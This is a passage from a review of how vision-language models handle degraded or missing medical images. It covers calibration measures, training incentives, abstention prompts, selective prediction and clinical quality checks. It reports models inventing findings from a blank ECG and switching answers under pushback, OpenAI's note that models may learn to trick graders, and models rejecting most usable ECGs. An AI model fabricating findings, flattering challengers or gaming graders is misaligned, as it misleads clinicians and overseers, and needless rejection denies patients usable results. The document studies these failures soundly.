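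Accuracy also depended on the kind of damage. Averaged over the mild and severe levels, artefacts such as streaks in CT and ghosting in MRI lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while changes in brightness and contrast lowered it by 2.0. "Motion interference", which despite its name consists of rotated and shifted images, lowered it by 4.6. In this benchmark, motion blur counts as blur and ghosting as an artefact.

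To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model the same question ten times, with a setting that allows its replies to vary. They then calculated how much the replies agreed:

*C* = 1 − *H* / ln *K*

Here *H* is the entropy of the ten replies, calculated with the earlier formula from the share that chose each option, and *K* is the number of options. If all ten replies are the same, *C* is 1. On a question with four options, a nine-to-one split gives about 0.77, and an even split between two options gives 0.5.

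*Calibration shift* is the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration shift = average *C* − accuracy

A positive shift means the model is overconfident by this measure. For example, an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.56 give a shift of 0.24.

Liu and colleagues chart confidence at each severity level and report that it exceeded accuracy for every model at every level, by a margin that grew from clean to severe. Average confidence must therefore have been above 61.5% on clean images and above 55.7% on severely damaged ones, and it can't have fallen as much as accuracy did. They call this pattern the "AI Dunning-Kruger effect", after the psychological idea that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves.

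The shift can rise even when a model becomes less confident. Suppose average confidence fell from 85% to 80% while accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%. The shift would rise from 23.5 to 24.3 points, which meets their definition of the effect, even though confidence fell almost as much as accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models tended to have a larger shift on severely damaged images. This may follow partly from the formula, which subtracts accuracy from confidence. If all 40 models were equally confident, the least accurate would still have the largest shift.

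The number of options also affects the result. If a model picks two of four options five times each, its confidence is 0.5. If one of the two is right, its accuracy is also 0.5 and the shift is 0. On a question with eight options, the same split gives a confidence of 0.67 and a shift of 0.17, so the model would look overconfident only because the question had more options.

### Why MedQ-Deg can't measure quality flags

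The radiologists reviewed every damaged image with its question and removed those where the damage had destroyed the features needed for the answer. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, images where the severe damage was barely visible, and several other kinds of faulty item. They discarded about 8.3% of the items in total. The remaining images should all be readable, so MedQ-Deg measures overconfidence on difficult images but doesn't test how models handle unusable ones.

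A test of quality flags needs the images the radiologists removed as too damaged. The severely damaged images they kept could serve as readable controls.

The prompt also doesn't allow flags, because it requires the model to reply with a single letter and nothing else. If a model writes a sentence anyway, the scoring program uses the first capital letter in the reply, and a reply with no capital letter counts as wrong. Taken literally, this rule would score "Cannot tell, the image is too blurred" as answer C, which would earn a point whenever C was correct.

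### When agreement is only a habit

The confidence score measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, which may have little to do with the image. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every chest X-ray question in the test by Lotfinia and colleagues. A model that answered "yes" ten times for every image would have a confidence of 1 at every severity level. If the correct answer were "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, its accuracy would be 50% and its calibration shift 0.5. It would look extremely overconfident, but no one could tell from its replies how well it could judge a damaged image.

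Because calibration shift is an average, it can also hide errors that cancel out. It is 0 if a model is overconfident on half of the questions and equally underconfident on the other half. It also doesn't measure whether confidence scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which a system needs if it declines to answer when its confidence is low.

The black-image control can also reveal whether a model gives the same answer regardless of the image. If a model answers "no" all ten times when asked whether a blurred X-ray shows an effusion, and does the same with a black image, its consistency is not evidence that it could detect the lungs.

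## Why models trained to be helpful answer anyway

A model that diagnoses from an unusable image may have failed to detect the damage, or it may have detected the damage and answered anyway. The second case is usually attributed to training. Nearly every image question in the training data may come with an answer, the people or programs that grade replies may prefer complete ones, and the benchmarks developers compete on may give no credit for declining. All three explanations are plausible, but some are better supported than others.

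### Examples that always have an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large collection. Then, in instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good replies and adjust it to make those replies more probable. If a million of these examples ask about an image and only 100 of the replies call the image unreadable, a model that copied those proportions would call an image unreadable once in 10,000 questions. A model could do better by learning what those 100 images have in common, but it would have few examples to learn from.

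This explanation is an inference about datasets that companies mostly keep private. Liu and colleagues' similar suspicion about medical training data is also untested. Some public datasets, such as VizWiz, include unanswerable questions. None of the studies discussed here tests the explanation directly by training two copies of a model on data that differ only in how many examples of declining to answer they contain.

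There is also a mathematical reason to expect guessing, even from a model trained on text without errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues link writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. They then prove that:

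error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text. If false statements far outnumber valid ones and *δ* is small, a model that mislabels 10% of the mix will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A ruined scan is similar, because nothing in the picture predicts the answer. But the result applies to models just after the first stage of training, and it doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate its training text poorly.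 Later training could in principle teach a model when to decline.

### Rewards for a complete reply

In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and a program learns to predict which replies they will favour. Developers then adjust the model to earn higher rewards from that program, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the effect on each reply's score is simple:

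new score = old score + reward / *β*

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to where it started. In the invented pneumonia example, the complaint "the image is unreadable" had a probability of 21% after severe blur. Suppose *β* is 1 and graders who never look at the scan favour a diagnosis over a complaint, so each diagnosis earns a reward of 1. The complaint's probability then falls to 9%. If the graders do check the scan and give the complaint a reward of 2 when the scan is ruined, its probability rises to about 67%. The same training method can therefore discourage or encourage quality flags, depending on what the graders reward.

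OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that models trained to reason may become overconfident because confident answers earn high rewards, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that models may learn to trick graders who make mistakes. These explanations deserve some weight because OpenAI can inspect its own training, but they are not controlled experiments. OpenAI also acknowledges that making a model less flattering and agreeable can reduce user satisfaction. Graders who reward whatever pleases users could therefore reward a confident answer over honestly saying that the image is unusable.

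Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which preference training reduced false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so it does not always make models guess. It is more likely to do so when graders can't tell a guess from a well-founded answer, as with a text-only grader that isn't given the X-ray.

### Tests that give nothing for declining

Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on benchmarks. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine mark each reply right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply with invented facts.

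Guessing never loses points under right-or-wrong marking, and Kalai and colleagues found that such marking was common among the benchmarks they chose to survey. They infer from developers' incentives that chasing high scores leads them to train models to guess. They did not train a model with and without such marking to see whether its behaviour changed.

Image benchmarks can create the same incentive. MedQ-Deg and DriveBench, described earlier, both reward a lucky guess more than a correct warning about image quality. Yu and colleagues responded to such scoring in a driving competition by prompting their model not to hedge. But that prompt doesn't show how much benchmarks influence the training of large commercial models.

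Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They would rather change the scoring of tests that developers already care about. By the same reasoning, adding unusable images to popular medical benchmarks might help more than publishing a separate benchmark that tests whether models flag poor image quality.

### When the text already gives an answer

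A model may also answer when an image is unusable because it hardly needs the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with text from the patients' records and asked whether each case was normal or abnormal, a task on which random guessing would score 50%. They also removed the X-ray or the text, or replaced one of them with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

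| % correct | Both | Text only | X-ray only | Opposite text | Opposite X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 50 | 20 | 78 |

GPT-5 did no better with the X-ray than without it, and when the text and the X-ray disagreed, it nearly always followed the text. A model that works this way could keep answering when the X-ray is too blurred to use, even if training never rewarded it for complete replies.

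Following the text was often sensible if it included a radiologist's findings, but it's unclear whether it did. Restrepo and colleagues describe it as clinical history in one place and as a report of the findings in another. The replacement X-rays were clear, so the experiment didn't test whether models flag unreadable images. Reliance on text explains why a model has an answer to give when an X-ray is unreadable, but not why it leaves out a warning, since it could give both.

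Restrepo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes models' reliance on text to training data that is mostly text, but they did not test that explanation themselves.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining, and it can show whether a model was already able to decline. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) damaged 1,000 photographs with noise, blur and other effects at increasing strengths, and asked six VLMs from 2024 and early 2025 to sort them into ten everyday categories, such as cat, dog and car. With a plain prompt, accuracy fell as the damage grew.

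They then added one line telling the models to return "unknown" for an ambiguous image that they could not classify with confidence. With this line, the models rejected more photographs as the noise increased, and they were right much more often about the ones they still classified. Llama 3.2, for example, had labelled a very noisy photograph of a cat "dog", but returned "unknown" with the extra line. Some larger models rejected such photographs without the line.

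The same approach worked on a stranger input. Wang and Nalisnick drew random lines and asked Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, whether this "ECG" (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) was normal. The model described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and called the tracing normal. When the prompt allowed "unknown", it replied that the picture did not resemble an ECG. Only the prompt had changed, so an inability to detect the problem can't explain the first answer. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that models follow instructions too strictly, and an instruction to choose between "normal" and "abnormal" gives them no way to object. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training made Qwen behave this way.

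Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to sort 5,000 photographs of galaxies into four shapes. Volunteers had already classified the photographs, and the models made more mistakes where the volunteers disagreed more. But giving the models the option to reject a photograph barely improved their accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers had each model write captions for the same picture repeatedly, with a setting that lets its wording vary. They converted each caption into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were:

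caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of captions

Captions of everyday photographs became more varied as damage increased, and rejected pictures had more varied captions than classified ones. Captions of galaxies stayed equally varied however much the volunteers disagreed. The models apparently did not detect the ambiguity in these pictures, so they had no uncertainty to report. Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked knowledge of galaxies, but they did not test this by adding that knowledge.

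Both patterns could appear in medicine. A prompt line that allows the model to flag poor image quality might help with heavy noise, which most models can detect when asked. It may help much less with MRI artefacts, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than guessing when Zhou and colleagues asked about them directly.

### A blank ECG and ten challenges

Permission to abstain also had a limited effect in *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with five options and a medical image. They gave each question to an unnamed leading commercial VLM twice, once with its image and once with a white rectangle of the same size. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, allowed the model to abstain if the image was missing or unreadable.

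The model never abstained at first when it had the real image. With the white rectangle, it abstained on 6 of the 60 questions in one run and 4 in another. It described the image as blank on 35 of the 60, but still answered 29 of those 35 confidently. It had detected the problem in those 29 cases, so something between detecting the blank image and choosing a reply must have caused it to answer.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable. In earlier tests, the model answered 38 of the questions correctly every time, with or without the image, because the written description of the patient was enough. A doctor could find it helpful to read that the image is blank but the history suggests a particular diagnosis. The examination format also requires a choice. The 29 answers are therefore good evidence that detecting a blank image doesn't stop the model from answering, but weaker evidence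 that the model should have declined to answer every time.

Felizzi and colleagues then challenged each answer ten times in a row. In one version, they only asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider carefully. In the other, they claimed that three independent specialists had agreed on a particular wrong option.

| Challenge | Changed at once, real image | Changed at once, blank image | Average changes in ten turns |
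|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Three invented specialists | 94.4% | 98.1% | 1.9 |

Seeing the real image did not clearly help the model defend its answer under either challenge. Whenever the specialists changed its answer on the first attempt, the model switched to the option they favoured and usually stayed there. The model kept switching options when it met simple doubt.

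One question asked about an ECG. Given the white rectangle, the model correctly replied that the image was empty and that it could not assess the rhythm or any of the waves. It added that in a real examination it would ask for the image to be displayed properly, then answered C. After the first "Are you sure?", it claimed to see a tracing on closer inspection, described an irregular rhythm and changed its answer to B. After the second challenge, it gave an incompatible reading and chose D. After the third, it admitted that the image did seem empty and that it had tried to see something that perhaps was not there, then answered E.

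Over the ten challenges, the model's answers were C, B, D, E, A, D, B, E, C, A, D. The white rectangle stayed the same, so the new findings must have come from the conversation. If training rewarded replies that accept criticism and offer something new, it is unsurprising that the model "found" a tracing on a second look. But this is a guess about the model's training, and Felizzi and colleagues studied only its behaviour.

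Challenges also overturned every initial abstention. If a doctor doubts a quality flag and asks the model to look again, the model could therefore replace a correct warning with an invented finding. Testers can check whether a model will keep its flag by following it with one neutral challenge and recording both replies.

The exact rates may not apply to other models. A second VLM, from another company, changed its first answer on only 34.2% of 38 questions when the invented specialists objected to an answer based on the real image, and on 36.8% when the image was blank. Repeating the same challenge ten times is also unnatural, and the first model commented on the repetition in 87 of 120 conversations about the specialists. This doesn't affect the replies to the first challenge, since nothing had been repeated yet.

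### Training a model to admit that an image is missing

If training makes models answer, different training should be able to make them decline. OpenAI tried this with the reasoning version of GPT-5, giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI had removed important content, such as the image a question was about.

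OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This is the strongest evidence here that VLMs' habit of answering anyway can change.

The new rewards may not have caused the whole drop, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The test also closely resembles the training, and learning to report a missing chart evidently did not teach GPT-5 to decline everything it should. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline, GPT-5 declined 53% and o3 44%, according to OpenAI.

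In the *Mirage* test by Asadi and colleagues, which used questions without images, GPT-5 described the missing image more than 60% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 9% in the CharXiv test, but the two tests used different questions and may have used different versions or settings of GPT-5, so neither figure should be treated as the model's general rate. A missing image is also easier to detect than a blurred one, and the CharXiv result gives no false flag rate because every image was missing.

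The improvement was also fragile. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 at first seemed more willing than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. OpenAI then found that this was partly because some prompts had strict requirements, such as outputting only an integer. When a format instruction conflicted with abstaining, GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. This explanation comes from the developer's own tests and is consistent with the effect of forced choices described earlier.

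Statements about newer models mostly deal with missing information in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for more context much less often than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI lists as a weakness when information may be missing. GPT-5.4's score on the criteria that doctors had agreed on still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so an overall score can improve while this skill gets worse.

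OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is meant to fill routine gaps from context and ask a question when the answer could change the outcome. By that standard, a model given a ruined scan should ask for another one. However, OpenAI's description is about ambiguous instructions, and a model that follows it well with a vague request might follow it badly with a blurred X-ray.

Anthropic has also begun to measure related failures. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests separately for "input hallucinations", presumably claims about material the user never supplied. It also tests whether the model gives in to pressure. Both tests would be relevant to the blank ECG, although a model that does well on missing material may still be unable to judge a degraded scan.

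### The cost of declining too often

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can cause mistakes as easily as rewarding it for answering. In the invented example, the reply "the image is unreadable" had a probability of 3.5% on a clear X-ray. If graders gave that reply a reward of 2 whether or not the image was readable, its probability on clear X-rays would rise to 21%. Training therefore needs to include readable images and penalize that reply on them.

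Wang and Nalisnick's results show how large the problem can be. In one test, the models had to classify 1,800 everyday photographs and reject 1,200 that fitted none of the categories. In another, they had to classify 1,000 real ECGs as normal or abnormal and reject 500 drawings of random lines. The researchers report precision and recall (the share of unsuitable pictures that a model rejected), from which one can work out how many suitable pictures it rejected too:

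suitable pictures rejected = unsuitable pictures rejected × (1 / precision − 1)

| Model | Everyday photographs wrongly rejected | Random lines rejected | Real ECGs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 100% | 89% |

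GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but it also rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real ECGs. It rejected only about 2% of the suitable everyday photographs, so the problem was specific to ECGs. A larger model didn't help either, since Qwen 2.5 72B rejected far more real ECGs than the 7B version.

If a clinic used a model with GPT-4o-mini's rates on 1,000 ECGs, of which 50 were unusable, the model would reject all 50 but also about 845 of the 950 usable ones. Staff would have to check nearly 900 tracings by hand, so the model would save them almost no work. Only about one rejection in 18 would be correct, and people who see that many false warnings may stop paying attention to the real ones.

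GPT-4V and Ovis2.5-2B, described earlier, also declined many questions about clear images, though GPT-4V's replies were policy refusals.

GPT-4o-mini may have been right to reject some of the ECGs, even though the tracings were clear. The prompt allowed "unknown" both for a picture that did not look like an ECG and for one that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal. If GPT-4o-mini could not interpret ECGs, declining was better than guessing. A tester can separate these cases by offering one reply for a picture that nobody could use and another for a picture that the model can't interpret. An unusable picture needs to be retaken, while a clear picture that the model can't interpret should go to a person or a better model.

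## Building a system that declines

A hospital that wants a VLM to stop diagnosing from ruined scans can run a separate program that checks each image before the model receives it. The hospital can also calculate a reliability score for every answer and send the low-scoring cases to a doctor, or use a model trained to flag unusable images itself. These designs use different information, so they fail in different cases.

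| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check | The image | "Pass" or "take another picture" | It doesn't know the question |
| Reliability score | The model's answer, probabilities or internal numbers | A score that decides between answering and handing over | The score can stay high when the image is bad |
| Training to flag | The image and the question | An answer or a quality flag | The model may start rejecting usable images |

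### Checking the image first

IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is a working precedent for a system that declines unusable images. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It consists of two programs and is not a VLM. The quality program checks whether four photographs of the retinas show the right area and whether their focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. Within seconds, it reports to the operator whether the set is sufficient and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The diagnostic program looks for disease only in sets that pass.

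*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert readers graded separate, more detailed photographs of 852 patients. IDx-DR gave 819 of these patients (96.1%) a result and reported insufficient image quality for the other 33.

That success rate depended on retakes. Only 64.7% of patients had a complete set of good photographs after the first attempt, so a system that allowed no retakes would have turned away more than a third. Another 11.7% needed one or two retakes, and 23.6% needed three to five. The same share needed drops to widen their pupils, which suggests that staff used the drops after repeated failures.

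Ten of the 33 rejected patients (30%) had disease serious enough to refer, compared with about 24% of those who got a result. A rejection therefore can't count as a negative result. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 diseased patients it graded, or 87.4%. If all ten diseased patients it rejected saw a specialist who found the disease, the whole process would detect 183 of 208, or 88.0%. If they went home without follow-up, it would detect 173 of 208, or 83.2%.

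### When rejection costs the patient a day

Google's system for the same disease worked less well in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that the system's quality threshold was hard to meet in the conditions there. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

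Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. This way, the software could stay as strict as before while fewer patients made unnecessary trips.

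The Thai figure counts images and the IDx-DR figure counts patients after retakes, so the two figures don't show that Google's quality check was five times as strict. On the first attempt, IDx-DR failed to get a full set of images from 35.3% of patients. Time for retakes and access to pupil-widening drops may explain much of the difference.

Newer field data show the opposite failure. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers 686 eyes photographed at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders called 50 of them ungradable. The AI system rejected four of those 50 and none of the other eyes, giving it a detection rate of 8% and a false flag rate of zero. A clinic that looked only at the share of eyes with a result would have seen over 99% and might have thought the system was working very well.

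Cataracts affected 21 of those 50 ungradable eyes, but none of the four that the AI rejected. A cataract clouds the lens, so retaking the photograph may not help. A useful quality check would distinguish patients who need another photograph from those who need to see an eye doctor.

Other published results are hard to compare. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later report from Thailand, states that 31.5% of 7,651 patients needed a referral, but that figure combines referrals for ungradable images, disease and poor eyesight. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results.

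### A check that doesn't know the question

IDx-DR's quality program can work from the photographs alone because the diagnostic program always checks for the same disease. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor that keeps essentially the same quality program, even though its handheld camera takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view.

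A VLM might get any question about an image. Suppose a hospital has 100 chest X-rays with enough blur to hide a small nodule but not a large effusion. Doctors ask about an effusion on 50 of them and about nodules on the other 50. A check that receives only the image cannot separate the two groups. If it rejects 80% of the X-rays, it will make about 40 correct flags and 40 false ones. On images like these, the detection rate and the false flag rate rise and fall together, however accurately the check measures blur.

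The hospital could write separate rules for common questions, such as requiring the bottom of the lungs to be in view for a question about effusion. Unusual questions would still get through without a suitable rule. A program that could judge any image against any question would need much of the VLM's own skill.

A general check is still useful for images that are bad for every purpose, such as a black frame. It also runs before the VLM, so a doctor never sees an invented diagnosis for the images it stops.

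### Answering only above a threshold

*Selective prediction* means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold and handing over the rest. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions. The paper also cites a version for mammography, in which a model handles the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the others.

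*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual definition. A system with confidence score *g* and threshold *τ* answers question *x* if:

*g*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

Two numbers describe the result at any threshold:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The tester sorts the answers from highest to lowest confidence, and the wrong ones turn out to be the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth. Lowering the threshold lets more answers through:

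| Answers let through | Coverage | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. If the hospital tolerates errors in at most 20% of the automated answers, it can automate six of the ten questions. With random scores, the risk would average 40% at every coverage, so abstaining would reduce the number of wrong answers only by leaving more questions to the doctor. The area under the curve measures the overall quality of the scores, with lower being better, but a hospital cares most about the part of the curve below its error limit.

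### Where the score comes from

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested this with MedGemma-27B on microscope images of bowel tissue. MedGemma gave the same confidence value for 96% of the images, so almost any threshold would accept nearly all of its answers or nearly none. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.499 on one set of images and 0.528 on another, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple rule based only on the tissue type MedGemma named did better.

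Results were similarly poor for brain MRI. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), six VLMs answered nearly every question, and their average stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. The most accurate model was also the most overconfident when wrong, so choosing a model for its accuracy would not have solved the problem.

Another score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a common version, which multiplies the probabilities of all *n* pieces of the answer:

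*g* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's pieces favours short answers. Five pieces at 90% each give a score of 59%, while one piece at 80% gives 80%, even if the longer answer is more reliable. The same paper also uses a *selector*, a small network that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Its inputs are numbers representing the image and the question, the model's internal state as it starts to answer, and the answer's probability.

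These scores don't necessarily fall when the picture gets worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a model's confidence did not reflect a reduction in the visual information it received, whether the researchers measured confidence by what the model stated or by its probabilities. Many tests would miss this because, as *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) points out, most evaluations of uncertainty scores use well-formed questions, a fixed type of input and answer lists that always contain a correct option.

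### Seven scores on medical images

*Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared seven ways of calculating confidence, using five open models and three sets of medical questions: SLAKE (mostly CT, MRI and X-ray), GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) and PATH-VQA (tissue under a microscope).

Three of the methods only send the model extra prompts. For example, P(True) measures the model's own assessment of whether its answer is true, and Prompt Ensemble combines several prompts. The other four train a small program on the model's internal numbers. Of these, SAPLMA reads the numbers after the answer, InternalInspector reads several kinds, and CCPS tests how stable they are under small changes.

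The fourth trained program, BICR, comes from *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026). During training, it receives the model's internal numbers for a real image and for a blacked-out one, and it is penalized if its confidence stays high without the picture. The penalty targets answers that come from the language prior. All four programs learned from ordinary photographs, so the medical questions tested whether their skill would transfer.

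The researchers measured the *safe yield*, the largest share of questions that a system could answer while keeping the error rate among its answers within a limit. The table uses a limit of 20%.

| % | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the models answer everything | 60.9 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Safe yield with perfect scores | 76.1 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| BICR | 34.6 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
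| P(True) | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternalInspector | 23.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Prompt Ensemble | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAPLMA | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-Probing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CCPS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the system could accept all the right answers and then add wrong ones until it reached the limit:

highest possible yield = accuracy / (1 − error limit)

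For SLAKE, the ceiling is 60.9% / 0.8, or 76.1%. The models' skill determines the ceiling, and the confidence score determines how close a hospital can get to it. BICR reached a little under half of the ceiling on SLAKE and almost none of it on the other two datasets.

The term "safe" overstates how reliable these answers are. On 1,000 SLAKE questions, BICR would let the models answer 346, and up to 69 of those answers (20%) could be wrong. With a 10% error limit, the models would answer only 12.1% of the questions. The definition also uses the threshold that works best on the test questions, so a hospital that copied it could exceed its error limit on new patients. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that each site must check the thresholds against its own cases.

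Some of the yield comes from easy questions. The models could answer every SLAKE question about the type of scan within the limit, because they were right 83% of the time without filtering. On questions about abnormalities, which matter more to a hospital, their accuracy was 43% and the safe yield was zero.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues emphasise BICR's low rate of confident mistakes. BICR gave a confidence above 0.8 to between 1% and 4% of wrong answers, compared with between 41% and 45% for P(True). This measure exaggerates the difference, because a method that rarely gives any answer a confidence above 0.8 will do well on it. A fairer comparison is the error rate among the tenth of answers that each method ranks highest. On SLAKE, that rate was 9.2% for BICR and 10.0% for P(True). On GMAI-MMBench, it was 25.2% for BICR and 29.2% for P(True). BICR did worse on PATH-VQA, at 47.3% against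 33.8%.

Rescaling can make a confidence score look better without making it more useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues adjusted P(True) so that its average confidence came much closer to its accuracy. But the adjustment kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so the safe yield on GMAI-MMBench stayed at essentially zero. No method came first in more than five of the 15 combinations of model and question set, so a hospital has good reason to test the exact model it plans to use.

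On some questions, replacing the real picture with a random one left the first piece of the model's answer unchanged. BICR was the only method that meaningfully lowered its confidence on those questions, which is the most encouraging result for unusable images. Its average confidence was also 7.4 points lower on SLAKE questions that mostly need general knowledge than on questions that need the image, compared with 2.2 points lower for P(True). But the model's answers to knowledge questions may still be correct, so deferring them would sometimes waste a doctor's time.

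These tests did not use images that experts had labelled unusable. The yields may not hold on such images, because in earlier work cited by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, programs that read a model's internal numbers got worse as the visual signal degraded.

### Asking for a better picture or a doctor

A low confidence score doesn't show whether a case needs a better image or a doctor. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* proposes a system that answers when it is reliable, asks for clarification when the input is corrupted, and abstains when the input is sound but the model is uncertain. Corrupted inputs include damaged images, garbled text, and images that don't match their text. In a clinic, a request for clarification could prompt a new scan, and an abstention could send the case to a specialist.

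To estimate reliability, the researchers trained a small network on the internal numbers of four medical VLMs without changing the VLMs themselves. The network needs only one run of the VLM. It improved AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy-based scores, including *semantic entropy*, which requires the model to answer several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Adapting the network took fewer than 500 labelled examples, few enough for a single hospital to collect.

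If an entropy score ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 60 of 100 pairs, a seven-point improvement would raise that to 67, which is useful but still leaves a third of the pairs misranked. ROC-AUC also doesn't measure whether the system chooses the right route. Sending a blurred scan to a specialist as a difficult case wastes the specialist's time, while sending back a clear scan of a rare disease for a retake delays treatment. A tester should count these two errors separately.

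### Training the model to flag

The model itself can be trained to decline based on both the image and the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes Rep2Act, a method that addresses the failure seen in the blank ECG example, where a model detects that the evidence is missing but answers anyway.

Rep2Act makes the model produce a routing token before its reply, either *A* for "answer" or *U* for "unanswerable". The researchers first find the layers of the model whose internal numbers best separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. One part of the training then uses those layers to reward the correct token, and another penalises tokens chosen by only a small margin. A third part trains the model to make its reply match the token, so that it doesn't choose *U* and then write a diagnosis.

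The token also makes errors easier to trace. If the model produces *A* for an unusable scan, it has misclassified the scan. If it produces *U* but still names a disease, its reply doesn't match its classification. A tester who sees only the reply, without the token, can't easily tell these two faults apart.

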